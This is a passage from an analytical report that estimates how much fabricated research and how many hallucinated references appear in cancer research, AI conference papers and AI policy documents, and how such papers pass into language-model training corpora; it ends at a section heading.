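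The undercount is probably much larger. Paper mills often write about non-coding RNAs, such as SNHG1, which cells copy from DNA but do not use to make proteins. *The Landscape of problematic papers in the field of non-coding RNA* (2025) lists 2,961 retracted papers on these molecules and 6,491 more that PubPeer users had criticised. A PubPeer comment is weaker evidence than a retraction, and some comments concern small mistakes. But if the criticism is right for even half of those 6,491 papers, journals have retracted fewer than half of the bad papers that readers have found. Zhou and colleagues also point to research on cardiac stem cells, which they describe as known to be fraudulent, where many retractions were expected but never came.

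### Flagged papers in cancer research

The cancer classifier can flag possible mill papers that haven't been retracted. For *Machine learning based screening of potential paper mill publications in cancer research*, Adrian Barnett and his colleagues trained it on the titles and abstracts of 2,202 retracted mill papers and the same number of comparison papers. They then ran it on 2,647,471 original cancer papers published between 1999 and 2024. They left out reviews and clinical trials because they expected mills to use different templates for those.

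The classifier flagged 261,245 papers, or 9.87%. The share rose from around 1% in the early 2000s to more than 15% by the early 2020s. The number of flagged papers peaked in 2022.

The share of papers flagged varied widely by country and field. The classifier flagged 36% of papers whose first author worked in China, compared with 20% for Iran and 2% for the United States. It flagged 22% of papers on gastric cancer. The share was above 10% in cancer biology and other fundamental research, but below 2% in epidemiology and in research on health systems and policy. Among the top tenth of journals by impact factor, the share reached 11.7% in 2022.

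### From flagged papers to fabricated papers

Some flagged papers are genuine and some fabricated papers escape, so the flagged share can be higher or lower than the true share. The two are related as follows:

flagged share = sensitivity × true share + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true share)

The first term is the fabricated papers that the classifier catches, and the other is the genuine papers that it wrongly flags. Solving for the true share gives a formula that Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published in 1978 for medical screening tests:

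true share = (flagged share + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Barnett and his colleagues tested the classifier on two sets of papers. In the set drawn from Retraction Watch, it caught 239 of 276 mill papers and correctly passed 263 of 275 comparison papers. That is a sensitivity of 86.6% and a specificity of 95.6%, so the true share would be

(0.0987 + 0.9564 − 1) / (0.8659 + 0.9564 − 1) = 0.0551 / 0.8223 ≈ 6.7%

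The other set came from lists that image investigators compiled. On this set, the classifier caught 2,698 of 3,094 mill papers and passed 3,073 of 3,100 comparison papers, which gives a true share of 10.4%. The table also includes two cases with hypothetical error rates to show how much the estimate depends on those rates.

| Error rates used | Sensitivity | Specificity | True share, 1999–2024 | True share, early 2020s |
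|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retraction Watch test set | 86.6% | 95.6% | 6.7% | 13.4% |
| Image investigators' test set | 87.2% | 99.1% | 10.4% | 16.8% |
| Supposed: more false alarms | 87% | 93% | 3.6% | 10.5% |
| Supposed: more missed fakes | 60% | 99.1% | 15.2% | 24.6% |

Given the classifier's measured error rates, the cancer literature contains between about 177,000 and 276,000 mill papers. The published confidence interval for the flagged share, 9.83% to 9.90%, covers only chance variation in a sample of 2.6 million papers and leaves out the far larger uncertainty about the classifier's errors.

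The classifier may raise more false alarms, because the comparison papers were unusually reputable and an ordinary paper from a busy hospital may look more like a mill product than they do. It may also miss more fakes, because it was trained only on papers from mills that had already been caught, and its developers expect it to miss papers from other kinds of mills.

The classifier wrongly flagged 4.4% of genuine papers in the Retraction Watch test. At that rate, it would have flagged at least 4% of papers from the early 2000s even if none were fabricated, but it flagged only about 1%. Applying the Retraction Watch error rates to that 1% gives an impossible −4% for the true share of fabricated papers. The classifier's specificity must therefore have been about 99% or better on those older papers and, by the same reasoning, must be at least 98% on American papers. This favours the 10.4% estimate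 over the 6.7% one.

But Chinese papers account for 68% of the flags, and nobody has measured how often the classifier wrongly flags genuine Chinese papers. If it does so for a fifth of them and performs elsewhere as it did on the image investigators' set, the true share for all cancer papers would be about 7%. A range of 7–10% seems reasonable for the whole period, with a higher share in recent years. An earlier estimate of 3% for biology and medicine as a whole could also be right, since cancer research seems to attract more paper mills than most fields.

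Even a perfectly corrected estimate would include only papers that resemble the mill papers in the training data, so it would miss most fraud by individual researchers.

Journals have reported that from 2% to 46% of the manuscripts submitted to them came from paper mills. These rates don't measure the mills' share of the published literature, because editors reject some of these manuscripts and mills send the same manuscript to several journals.

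### How fast the number is growing

In a 2025 PNAS study, Richardson and others estimated that the number of suspected paper-mill articles was doubling about every 1.5 years, compared with about every 15 years for scientific publications as a whole. Their count relies on lists of suspected articles, so it rises when mills produce more and when investigators search harder. The study is good evidence that the problem is growing faster than the scientific literature, but the exact doubling time is less certain.

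Other measures grow more slowly. Zhou and colleagues found that retracted articles, counted by year of publication, increased by 22.3% a year between 2000 and 2022, while publications increased by 6.2% a year up to their 2021 peak. At those rates, retracted articles double about every 3.4 years and publications about every 11.5 years. The retraction growth rate is higher because the period ends in 2022, the worst year on record, to which the Hindawi cleanup contributed heavily. In the cancer literature, the share of papers flagged rose about fifteenfold over roughly two decades, doubling about every five years.

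All of these series suggest rapid growth up to 2022. The trend since then is unclear from them because retractions take years and the classifier may miss newer, AI-written templates.

### Papers with hallucinated references

Hallucinated references are easier to measure than fabricated data. Zhao and colleagues looked for them among 111 million references from 2.5 million papers in four archives: arXiv (preprints in physics, mathematics and computer science), bioRxiv (biology preprints), SSRN (working papers in law, the social sciences and the humanities) and PubMed Central (published biomedical papers). For PubMed Central, they used a 10% random sample of papers from recent years.

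A program searched for each cited title in an index built from the scholarly databases Semantic Scholar and OpenAlex, and found 95.1% of them. A language model then removed references to web pages and other non-academic sources and helped repair badly extracted titles. After a second search, 1.54% of references remained unmatched, and the team looked for those in Google Scholar.

Some references still had no match, but many of these were real. Zhao and colleagues therefore estimated the overall share of hallucinated references rather than judging each one. The unmatched share had been fairly stable from 2020 until late 2022, before chatbots came into wide use, so they took that level as the ordinary error rate and attributed only the later excess to language models. If 1% of references had no match in 2022 and 1.4% had none in 2025, they would estimate that 0.4% of references in 2025 were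 hallucinated.

| Archive | Hallucinated share of references, August 2025 | Estimated number that month | Rise in share of papers with up to a tenth of references unmatched |
|---|---|---|---|
| arXiv | 0.39% | 3,353 | 3.6 points |
| bioRxiv | 0.21% | 478 | 1.5 points |
| SSRN | 1.91% | 767 | 7.4 points |
| PubMed Central | 0.27% | 8,140 | 1.4 points |

The total for 2025 comes to 146,932, assuming the trends up to August continued until December. The steepest rise began in mid-2024, about 18 months after ChatGPT's release. Zhao and colleagues suggest that the delay reflects the later arrival of AI search and research assistants, which supply references as well as prose.

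The baseline method would overestimate hallucinations if authors had other reasons to cite more untraceable works after 2022. However, the excess was larger in arXiv subfields where abstracts showed more signs of AI-assisted writing (a correlation of 0.44), as one would expect if language models were the main cause. The method also misses citations of real works that don't support the claims they are cited for. Zhao and colleagues think this error is more common than invented titles, and nobody can yet detect it reliably.

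arXiv's moderation removed few of the invented references. The audit team obtained 30,981 submissions that moderators had rejected. The rejected manuscripts from August 2025 had a hallucination rate of 2.2%, 4.5 times the rate in accepted ones. But so many more papers were accepted that an estimated 78.8% of the non-existent references passed moderation. The current figure may be lower because arXiv introduced a one-year ban for hallucinated references after the audit period (Semafor, *AI-generated papers flood submissions to scientific journals*, May 2026).

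Peer review also removed few hallucinated references. Zhao and colleagues followed 2,241 bioRxiv preprints with unmatched references to their published versions and found that 85.3% of the hallucinated references were still there. The lowest tenth of journals by impact had markedly higher rates of hallucinated references and the highest tenth had markedly lower ones, with no clear trend in between.

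The biomedical audit by Maxim Topaz's team found much lower rates of fabrication than Zhao and colleagues did. Retraction Watch reports that one paper in 2,828 had a fabricated reference in 2023, one in 458 in 2025, and one in 277 in the first seven weeks of 2026. According to HealthDay's *audit study reveals fabricated references used in number of medical papers*, the team found 51.3 fabricated references per 10,000 papers in the last quarter of 2025. Papers in Zhao and colleagues' PubMed Central sample have about 51 references each, so their rate of 0.27% of references is equivalent to nearly 1,400 per 10,000 papers. That is about 27 times the audit's figure, although both studies used the same archive.

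The difference in method probably explains much of this gap. According to CIDRAP, Topaz's team compared each reference with the database record for its identifier, the number that links a citation to a specific work. The team verified only 97 million of the archive's 126 million structured references, and an invented reference that never had an identifier may have escaped the check. Topaz's figure is therefore close to a minimum, while Zhao and colleagues' figure includes anything that raised the share of unmatched references above its old level. The rate rose steeply in both audits.

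Nature concluded from its own analysis that tens of thousands of publications from 2025 might include invalid AI-generated references, according to Retraction Watch's *‘Give this paper a good review’*.

### Computer science and AI

Computer science has one of the highest retraction rates of any field. Zhou and colleagues found 34.0 retractions per 10,000 articles in electrical engineering and computer science, about ten times the rate in physics. In human-computer interaction, a small category, publishers have retracted 9% of journal articles published since 2000 and 47% of those published in 2022. Within that category, the rate for the subtopic of AI-enhanced learning is about 35%.

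These numbers are poor evidence of how often results are fabricated. Fake peer review, in which someone arranges favourable reports from invented or complicit reviewers, was involved in 94% of the retractions in human-computer interaction. No independent expert checked the work in those cases, but it may still be real. Zhou and colleagues' data also come from journals and exclude conference abstracts, whereas many of the most important AI papers appear at conferences.

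Sokolov has compiled nearly 15,000 retraction records focused on computer science. Direct misconduct over authorship accounts for less than 2% of them, and problems with peer review are a more common reason. The low share doesn't mean that sales of authorship are rare, Daily Baltic explains, because publishers can usually give only the reasons they can prove, and a private sale leaves no clear trace in the paper.

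*Computer-generated content as a structural cause of journal retractions, 2020–2026* (Sokolov, 2026) reports that 23.6% of 2025 retractions across all fields carried a Retraction Watch tag for computer-aided or computer-generated content. None of that year's cases came from Hindawi, so the problem has outlasted the cleanup there. The percentage doesn't measure fabrication, however, because the tag can also apply to a real study with undisclosed AI-written text.

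Papers that use AI methods in other sciences also have higher retraction rates than other papers in the same fields. In dentistry, the field with the smallest gap, *When AI Meets Science* (2026) reports 0.92 retractions per 1,000 publications for work that uses AI and 0.44 for other work. This may be because paper mills add a fashionable method to routine topics, or because publishers examine such papers more closely. These papers mostly apply AI to other subjects, so their retraction rates are weak evidence about research on AI itself.

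Two professional societies, IEEE and the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), publish much of the conference literature in computing. IEEE's retraction rate is 17.7 per 10,000 papers, and ACM's is 5.65. The details of ACM's record suggest that its papers are not three times as reliable, despite the lower rate.

ACM made 347 of its 354 retractions in a single quarter of 2021, when it withdrew papers from two conference proceedings, mostly because of compromised peer review. The other seven amount to roughly one in 90,000 of its publications, which number about 626,000. ACM's digital library opened in 1997, but its first recorded retraction was in 2020. ACM did not cite plagiarism for any of its retractions, although it is a reason for 31% of retractions across the ten publishers.

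Oppenlaender thinks the best of three explanations is ACM's policy, in which ACM describes its threshold for retraction as "extremely high". Under the COPE guidelines, clear evidence that the findings are unreliable is enough, but ACM is a COPE member only for 48 journals and not for the rest of its publications. Another explanation is that ACM's authors may be unusually honest, but they work in the same fields as IEEE's authors and face the same pressure to publish, and many researchers publish with both societies. The third is that ACM may be worse at finding problems, which could explain a low number of retractions but less easily the complete absence of common reasons for retraction over more than two decades.

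ACM can also remove a paper entirely and place it in what it calls a "dark archive", which the public cannot see. Nobody outside ACM can check how many papers are there or why. Because ACM almost never retracts individual papers, its retraction rate would be low whether or not its literature was clean. These practices don't prove that ACM has published fabricated research.

IEEE's higher retraction rate partly reflects its own effort to retract papers. It announced a proactive approach to retraction in 2019, and its numbers rose in the following years. Retraction Watch has tagged 9,526 of IEEE's 10,094 retractions as giving limited or no information, so an outsider usually can't tell whether the data were invented.

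The evidence on computer science is better for hallucinated references. Zhao and colleagues found markedly higher rates of them in computer science and the social sciences than in other fields, and the cases at NeurIPS and ACL show that leading AI conferences are affected too. But the number of hallucinated references is not a measure of how many AI papers are fabricated.

### What paper mills offer for sale

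For their BuyTheBy dataset, Richardson and colleagues collected 18,710 advertisements that seven sellers of authorship posted on websites and Telegram between 2020 and 2026. The sellers listed prices for 20,598 positions on 5,567 products. Most positions were authorships of articles, but one business also sold patents and textbook chapters. The median price was $788 for first authorship of an article and $420 for fifth authorship, and the most expensive position cost $5,631.

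Computing is part of this market. Among advertisements that named a publisher, 101 named IEEE, second only to Elsevier with 112. One business, apparently in India, sold places on IEEE conference papers for about a month in 2024 and raised its price twice in that time. Investigators have linked 1,720 IEEE papers to advertisements, which suggests that at least some such offers led to publications.

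Peetsalu (2026) reported in *Experiment* that the science desk of Estonia's public broadcaster, ERR, tested how easy it was to buy authorship. The reporters took contact details from Facebook groups with names like "Free Scopus publication and research help" and wrote to seven providers on WhatsApp. Offers arrived within half an hour, one of them for $800, according to Daily Baltic's *Paper mills offered research paper authorship for up to $800* (2026). That is almost exactly the median in the BuyTheBy data. The experiment is good evidence that mills are easy to reach, but it doesn't show that their offers lead to published papers.

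The number of fabricated papers can't be reliably estimated from the number of advertisements. Richardson and colleagues chose seven sellers whose advertisements were easy to collect, and none appears to operate in China, which produced most of the flagged cancer papers. Mills often change a paper's title and journal after advertising it, and some advertised papers may never appear. One business in Russia noticed that researchers were monitoring its website and added 17,763 fake contracts with titles taken from published articles. The researchers could exclude them only because each had a price of zero and no working purchase button.

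The supply of fraudulent papers could easily grow. Singer (2025), in *Confronting the inevitable*, argues that text-generating AI is pushing the cost of producing each additional one toward zero, while peer review remains expensive. Prices for authorship have not obviously collapsed, though, perhaps because customers pay mainly for a place in an indexed journal or conference, which AI has not made free.

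### Which fields have estimates

Cancer research has the best estimate of fabricated papers, because researchers there have screened millions of abstracts with a classifier that has measured error rates. In non-coding RNA research, long lists of criticised papers give a rough minimum. Biomedicine as a whole has two large reference audits and the older 3% estimate. Most other fields have only retraction rates and the very rough estimates by Bless and colleagues.

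There is no credible estimate of how many papers are fabricated in machine learning, AI safety or AI governance. Governance writing in the grey literature lacks even retraction rates. SSRN's high rate of hallucinated references is a reason for concern about policy research, but that rate combines law, the social sciences and the humanities.

The cancer estimate can't be extended to AI research. Barnett and his colleagues built a classifier for cancer alone because they expected mill templates to be specific to a field and a type of article. The classifier was trained on papers about subjects such as microRNAs in liver tumours, and its accuracy on papers about neural networks is unknown. The rate also varies more than tenfold within cancer research, from below 2% for health policy to 22% for gastric cancer. The cancer average is therefore a poor guide even to cancer policy papers, and probably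 a worse one to papers on AI policy.

The conditions that attract paper mills also differ between cancer research and machine learning. Barnett and his colleagues attribute the problem in cancer research to strong pressure to publish, data that are easy to fake and too few qualified reviewers. Accuracy scores in machine learning are also easy to invent, and the field is growing very fast, which Zhou and colleagues found often goes together with high retraction rates. But many machine-learning researchers release their code and test their systems on public datasets, so a reader with enough computing power can sometimes repeat the experiment. The true rate of fabrication in machine learning could be higher or lower than in cancer research.

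Someone could build a similar classifier for machine learning papers, but they would need a few thousand confirmed fabricated papers to train it. ACM has retracted almost none, and IEEE's retraction notices seldom give enough information to tell which papers were fabricated. The ten-publisher comparison does not cover NeurIPS or ACL, which publish their own proceedings.

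## Fabricated material in policy documents and in writing about AI

Much writing on AI governance is grey literature, which organisations publish themselves, so no journal can retract it. An organisation that finds a serious error can correct, replace or delete the file, and seldom has to publish a notice. Deleting the file affects only the copies the organisation controls. In June 2026 KPMG, one of the four largest accounting and consulting firms, removed a report on AI from its websites. In December a search index still returned a stored copy of the Belgian edition, KPMG's *Total Experience* (2025), and the copy's opening pages show no sign of the withdrawal.

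This makes fabrication in policy writing hard to count, so most of the evidence comes from individual cases. In each case, the reference, the finding attributed to it, or the policy claim based on that finding may be false. One can be false without the others, as when a document cites a non-existent article for a true statement or cites a real article for a false statement.

### South Africa's draft AI policy

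South Africa's communications department began work on a national AI policy in 2024. Cabinet approved a draft on 25 March 2026, according to The Next Web, and the department published it on 10 April for two months of public comment. The draft proposed several new bodies, including a National AI Commission, an AI Regulatory Authority, an AI Safety Institute and a fund to compensate people harmed by AI.

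The 86-page document listed 67 references. On 24 April the organisation Article One wrote to the minister, Solly Malatsi, about problems with the draft, according to Moonstone's *Draft AI policy scrapped after fake citation findings*. The next day News24, a South African news outlet, published its own check of the references in *Govt's draft AI policy cites fictitious references experts believe are AI hallucinations* (2026).

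One reference named an "AI Policy Journal", but the reporters found no evidence that it exists. Others named real journals. The managing editor of the South African Journal of Philosophy said it had published neither the article attributed to it nor anything by an author with the surname Burman, the article's supposed co-author. The Journal of Ethics and Social Philosophy also denied publishing an article attributed to it, and the editor-in-chief of AI & Society could not find the one attributed to that journal.

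News24 concluded that at least six of the 67 references, or 9%, were invented, though its reporters could not settle every case. The share among academic references is probably higher, because some entries were submissions to a government inquiry or were not presented as journal articles.

The department at first said that "minor referencing discrepancies", whose source it was still trying to find, did not affect the draft's "substance, integrity or policy direction". But Malatsi withdrew the draft on 26 April. In a statement reproduced in the law firm Fasken's *The Hallucinatory Irony of it All*, he wrote that the failure was "not a mere technical issue" and had compromised the draft's integrity and credibility. He said the "most plausible explanation" was that the draft included AI-generated citations that nobody had properly checked, and he promised consequences for those responsible for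 drafting and quality assurance.

Malatsi did not name a tool or say whether AI had also written any of the text. Another law firm, DLA Piper, takes the references as a sign that AI tools generated the draft in *The Withdrawal of South Africa's Draft Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026). Six bad references are weak evidence of that, because people also use chatbots just to fill out a bibliography.

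The references were false, but it is less clear whether anything else in the draft was. News24 did not report which sentences relied on the invented articles, and titles such as "Challenges and Opportunities in Regulating AI" don't state a particular finding. A proposal to create an ombudsperson isn't true or false as a measurement is, though evidence can make it more or less sensible. Fasken points out that the draft built on a 2024 policy framework, which still stands, and expects the direction of policy to stay much the same.

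The department may therefore have been right that the substance did not depend on the references. If so, members of the public who commented on the draft could not tell which proposals had evidence behind them. DLA Piper also expects the withdrawal to cause a delay, possibly a long one. Under the original timeline, the government would have adopted the policy in 2025/26 and published requirements for high-risk uses of AI in 2026/27.

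### KPMG's report on AI agents

In October 2025, KPMG published *Total Experience*, which includes a customer survey based on 80,594 interviews in 16 countries and regions. It also describes companies that supposedly use AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks with little supervision. KPMG withdrew the report after UBS, the UK's National Health Service, Swiss Federal Railways and Transport for London told the Financial Times that its descriptions of their AI systems were wrong, according to The Next Web's *KPMG pulled its AI report*.

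The AI-detection company GPTZero had found the errors by checking the report's 45 citations, all of which belong to the company examples. GPTZero's *Chasing the Hallucinations* gives a verdict on each citation. Only five accurately identified a source. Another 28 had a wrong title, author or date but resembled a real press release or web page. GPTZero called 16 of these hallucinated and was unsure about the other 12. The last 12 of the 45 citations were too vague to trace. Most of the errors were therefore garbled references to real pages, unlike the wholly invented articles in the South African draft.

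GPTZero also judged whether the closest real source supported KPMG's claim. The counts below combine its two sets of verdicts for the 33 traceable citations.

| Verdict on the citation | Source supports the claim | Source partly supports it | Source does not support it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate (5) | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Unsure (12) | 5 | 1 | 6 |
| Hallucinated (16) | 6 | 4 | 6 |

The numbers are small, but the accuracy of a reference was a poor guide to the accuracy of the claim. Six of the 16 hallucinated references led to a source that fully supported what KPMG had written, compared with one of the five accurate references.

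KPMG falsely claimed that UBS had integrated AI agents into its investment advice, risk management and compliance monitoring, and cited a real FinTech Magazine article that doesn't describe agents. UBS called the information "factually incorrect", according to Engadget's *A report on the benefits of AI*. For a claim that the East Japan Railway Company uses agents to recommend trips and predict disruptions, KPMG cited a 2019 press release that doesn't mention AI. Its source for a claim about the telecoms company KPN refers to human agents, not AI agents.

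A claim can be true even if the cited source doesn't support it, and GPTZero acknowledges that consulting firms often cite a source for only part of a passage. The denials from UBS and the other organisations are stronger evidence, because those organisations know what systems they run. GPTZero sells the tool it used, so it has a commercial interest in finding errors, and it says the tool produces more false alarms than missed fakes. But it published its reasoning for every citation, so readers can check its verdicts.

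In this case, findings were false as well as references. The broader claim that large companies are starting to use AI agents may still be true, but these examples are poor evidence for it. GPTZero suspects that somebody asked an AI research tool for examples of companies using agents, and that the tool added agents to cases where the sources mentioned none. KPMG has not confirmed this, but said it was investigating and that it expects its people to validate content and verify sources.

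KPMG's report was online for about eight months. Trade publications and a Czech newspaper covered it, and some of the coverage repeated its statistic that 55% of chief executives rank AI as their top investment priority. KPMG's own survey of chief executives, released the same month, gives 71% for what appears to be the same question. GPTZero published conversations in which ChatGPT and Gemini cite the report.

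### Other governments and consulting firms

*Deloitte allegedly cited AI-generated research in a million-dollar report* (Paoli, 2025) describes a report that the consulting firm wrote for a Canadian province about its shortage of nurses and doctors. The Deloitte report cited several fake studies under the names of real researchers, who had not found what it attributed to them. The shortage existed regardless of these citations, and some of the advice may have been sound.

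Ansari (2026), in *Compound Deception in Elite Peer Review*, reports that Deloitte also refunded A$98,000 over a report in Australia and that the US government had to correct its "Make America Healthy Again" report. The White House press secretary, Karoline Leavitt, attributed the errors to "formatting issues". A month before KPMG's withdrawal, the consulting firm EY withdrew a report on loyalty programmes that appeared to contain fake footnotes. Bhattacharya (2026), in *Fake citations, nonexistent studies*, collected five cases in which AI-generated text or citations embarrassed governments.

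Most of these documents are about health or business. They are evidence of how governments and consultants now write, but only the South African draft set out a policy on AI.

### Audits of AI conferences

Some audits of AI research papers have checked every paper in a set. The most informative is *HalluCitation Matters* (Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe, 2026), which examined all 17,842 papers published in 2024 and 2025 at ACL, NAACL and EMNLP, three leading language technology conferences, including their workshops.

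A program extracted about 742,000 references, kept those that mentioned arXiv or one of the ACL conferences, and searched for each title in bibliographic databases. It scored the similarity of two titles as

similarity = 1 − (number of single-character edits needed to turn one title into the other) / (length of the longer title)

The program treated a similarity of 0.9 or higher as a match, which allows for small typing errors. For example, "Deep leaning" differs from "Deep learning" by one character out of 13, so the similarity is 0.92. The program found no match for 4,104 references in 2,950 papers, and the researchers looked these up by hand. They counted a reference as hallucinated if they could find no such paper, or if they found a similar one but at least two key details, such as the authors and page numbers, were wrong.

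Only 295 (10%) of the 2,950 papers the program flagged contained a hallucinated reference. The share rose from 5% among papers with a single unmatched reference to 77% among those with four or more.

In *GPTZero finds 100 new hallucinations in NeurIPS 2025 accepted papers*, Shmatko, Adam and colleagues describe how the company GPTZero ran its tool on 4,841 of the papers accepted at a different conference, NeurIPS 2025. GPTZero's staff then confirmed 100 hallucinated references. The post gives the number of affected papers as 51 in one place, but its table lists 53.

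| Audit | Papers checked | Papers with a hallucinated reference | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sakai and colleagues, three conferences, 2024 | 7,236 | 20 | 0.28% |
| Sakai and colleagues, three conferences, 2025 | 10,606 | 275 | 2.59% |
| Of which EMNLP 2025 | 4,167 | 154 | 3.70% |
| Shmatko and colleagues, NeurIPS 2025 | 4,841 | 53 | 1.1% |

All of these are minimum figures. Sakai and colleagues ignored references to most journals and to conferences outside their field. Shmatko and colleagues report finding hundreds of hallucinated references but list 100. The difference between the conferences may therefore come from the methods. The rise from 2024 to 2025 is more reliable because the researchers used the same method in both years.

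Hallucinated references appear in papers at leading conferences as well as in workshop and student papers. At EMNLP 2025, 3.3% of main conference papers had a hallucinated reference. GPTZero had earlier found 50 hallucinated references in papers under review for ICLR 2026, and reviewers had given some of those papers 8 out of 10, according to Ansari. In computing education, *Testing Our Foundations* (2026) found 30 hallucinated references in 14 papers. At SIGCSE, the largest conference in that audit, the number of hallucinated references rose from 3 in 2025 to 17 in 2026.

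Ansari sorted the 100 NeurIPS references by what was wrong with them. Of these, 66 were entirely invented and 27 mixed real and false details, such as a real paper with an added author. One person did the sorting, so the exact split is uncertain. Most of the affected papers had only one or two hallucinated references, though one had 13, and the papers' own results may still be sound.

Authors rarely admit to using AI to generate citations. *The Case of the Mysterious Citations* (2026) covers four conferences that required authors to disclose AI use, and none of the papers disclosed using it for citations.

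Some authors may not have known that the works they cited do not exist. Sakai and colleagues found that Google Scholar lists non-existent works, so an author who copies an entry from there can pick up a hallucinated reference without using a chatbot. Zhao and colleagues also found that such entries are increasingly common, with a steep rise since 2024.

Ansari proposes another route, in which a model learns a false reference from its training data and repeats it. The example is a non-existent work on depth estimation, cited in both a NeurIPS paper and the first version of an earlier preprint. These look like versions of the same project, since both present a method called NFL-BA, though Ansari treats them as separate papers. The authors probably just carried over their own reference list, so the example is very weak evidence that models learn false references this way.

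### Writing on AI safety and governance

Nobody appears to have estimated the rate of hallucinated references in writing on AI safety or governance. The closest evidence is Sakai and colleagues' breakdown of EMNLP 2025 papers by research area, which lists "Safety and Alignment in LLMs" among the areas with higher proportions of papers containing hallucinated references. That area was new that year, as were two others with high proportions, and the researchers suggest that conferences struggle to find qualified reviewers for new topics.

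This is a reason to suspect that safety research is no cleaner than the rest of the field, but we can't use it to estimate a rate for safety research as a whole. About 3% of papers were affected, so an area may have only a handful of cases, and two or three more could change its rank. EMNLP also publishes only part of safety research, much of which appears on company websites and blogs that the audit did not cover.

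Two of the database errors the researchers describe concern safety papers. Google Scholar listed a nonexistent 2024 ACL paper on "distraction-based attack prompts", supposedly a way to make language models ignore their safety training, and at least two real papers cite it. Google Scholar and Semantic Scholar also both left the first author's name off a real OpenAI study on benchmarks for safe exploration, meaning how a system can learn by trial and error without causing harm. That omission deprives someone of credit, but readers can still find the study and check its results, which they can't do with the nonexistent paper.

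arXiv has restricted two kinds of paper that are common in writing about AI. On 31 October 2025 it announced that its computer science section would accept review articles and position papers only after a journal or conference had accepted them through peer review. A review article surveys other people's work, and a position paper argues for a view, as many papers on AI governance do. arXiv's moderators had previously accepted such papers at their discretion. They were now receiving hundreds of reviews a month, arXiv explained, because language models had made them quick to write, and many were little more than annotated bibliographies.

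Reviews also have more opportunities for citation errors than other papers because they cite more references. The 50 AI survey papers in *Phantom Citations or Phantom Detectors?* (2026) contain 5,514 citations, or about 110 each, while the papers that Sakai and colleagues checked average 42. If each reference had the same chance of being hallucinated, a survey would contain about 2.6 times as many hallucinated references as one of those papers.

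The restriction applies to good and bad reviews alike, so it does not show how many were fabricated. It may also move some papers elsewhere, since an author whose position paper arXiv rejects can post it on a personal website or on SSRN, where the rate of hallucinated references is already much higher than on arXiv.

### Are the known cases rare or just rarely noticed?

The known cases could be a small share of a much larger problem, or press attention could make a few failures look common. The number of cases in the news doesn't show which is true, because it depends on how often anyone checks. Ten exposed policy documents with invented references would mean about 20 such documents in all if journalists and companies catch half of them, or 1,000 if they catch 1%.

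References seem to be checked rarely. In a survey for *GhostCite* (2026), 76.7% of reviewers said they do not thoroughly inspect them. The South African draft went through many versions and a Cabinet meeting before outsiders noticed the problem. Three to five experts reviewed each of the affected NeurIPS papers.

On the other hand, the exposed cases are a selected group. GPTZero found the KPMG report through an automated search for documents with hallucinated citations, and its article doesn't say how many documents the search didn't flag. News outlets also repeat one another's examples, so a reader who follows the subject will see the same few failures many times. The Next Web's article on KPMG, for instance, retells the South African and EY cases.

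The conference audits avoid this selection because they report how many papers they checked. At every conference in the table, they found no hallucinated references in at least 96% of papers. Hallucinated references are an even smaller share of all references. If NeurIPS papers have about 42 references each, the 100 confirmed cases are 0.05% of roughly 200,000 references. Zhao and colleagues' estimate for arXiv in August 2025 was still only 0.39%, or one reference in 256, but that is about eight times the NeurIPS rate, so GPTZero probably missed or left out many.

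For AI research papers, the evidence therefore supports a middle position, closer to the first reading. Far more papers are affected than make the news, and their number rose steeply in 2025, but they are still a small minority. No one has checked a representative sample of policy documents, so nobody knows how common the problem is there.

Such a check would not be very difficult. Somebody could draw 400 AI policy documents at random from the websites of governments, think tanks and consulting firms, and look up every reference by hand. If 12 of them had an invented reference, the true share would probably be between 1.5% and 5%. The checkers would also need to read the sources, because KPMG's claim about UBS had an accurate reference and would have passed a check of the references alone.

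## How fabricated papers enter training data and search results

Several steps can remove a fabricated paper before it reaches a language model through training or search. Most check a document's form, such as its length or language, and very few check whether its findings are true.

### From journal to training corpus

Peer review is the only step on a paper's way into training data where someone is supposed to judge whether the research is sound, and preprints and grey literature skip it. After publication, programs that process millions of documents mostly determine whether a paper is included.

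The best-documented example is peS2o, a collection of scholarly text that the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), a non-profit research institute, built for training language models. Its papers come from Semantic Scholar, Ai2's free search engine for research. Price (2025) reports in *The Semantic Scholar Open Data Platform* that the search engine indexes more than 200 million papers. An index of that size is meant to list the literature, not evaluate it, so it will usually include a fabricated paper published in an ordinary journal.

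Soldaini and Lo (2023), in *peS2o (Pretraining Efficiently on S2ORC)*, describe the filters that come next. A full paper must be in English, have a title and abstract, date from after 1969, and contain at least 500 words and five paragraphs. A program also scores each section by how common its words are on the web:

score = average of ln(each word's share of all words on the web)

A word that occurs once in every 100,000 words scores −11.5. The program deletes sections that average below −20, the score of a word that occurs about once in 485 million. This cutoff can catch garbled text from a bad scan, but not a tortured phrase such as "counterfeit consciousness", because both words are ordinary English.

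The second version of peS2o added a test for scanned abstracts with stray spaces inside words, such as "A b stra ct". This test seems to have removed nearly half of the abstracts, whose number fell from 59.4 million to 30.6 million. None of the listed rules removes a paper because a journal has retracted it.

Filters based on length or document type can also remove a correction but keep the error. peS2o drops abstracts of fewer than 50 words, which would exclude many short retraction notices. *Unfolding Scientific Papers into Multi-Turn Generation Trajectories for Continued Pre-Training* (Xu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a newer pipeline at ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok, for arXiv papers posted between 2006 and January 2026. The pipeline excludes errata, the notices in which authors correct their own mistakes.

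The ByteDance pipeline also uses language models to score papers for quality, and 1.8 million papers passed. This is closer to a check on truth, because a model might detect that a paper contradicts itself. But the model is given only the paper, so it has little basis for giving a low score to a fluent report of an experiment that nobody performed. No step in the pipeline checks whether the authors have withdrawn the paper.

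Both pipelines remove material that investigators use to detect fabrication. peS2o leaves out figures, tables and reference lists. The ByteDance pipeline keeps tables but removes figures, references, acknowledgments and funding statements. If a paper contains a duplicated western blot, both pipelines remove the image but keep the sentence describing its result.

Few hallucinated references can reach a model through text collections that leave out reference lists. Gracia (2026) checked 3,001 papers in peS2o for *Officially corrected errors persist in AI training data* and found that only three had a references section. However, any claim that relied on an invented reference is still in the text, and readers of the stripped version can't look up its source.

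Developers then remove duplicates. This would catch a manuscript that a mill sold unchanged to two journals, but not one that a language model reworded for each customer. It also wouldn't remove a false claim that appears in 50 differently worded papers.

No later step in pretraining removes individual papers. A developer may repeat scholarly text several times because it is better written than most web text, and this repetition increases the influence of both genuine and fabricated papers.

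### What is known about the corpora

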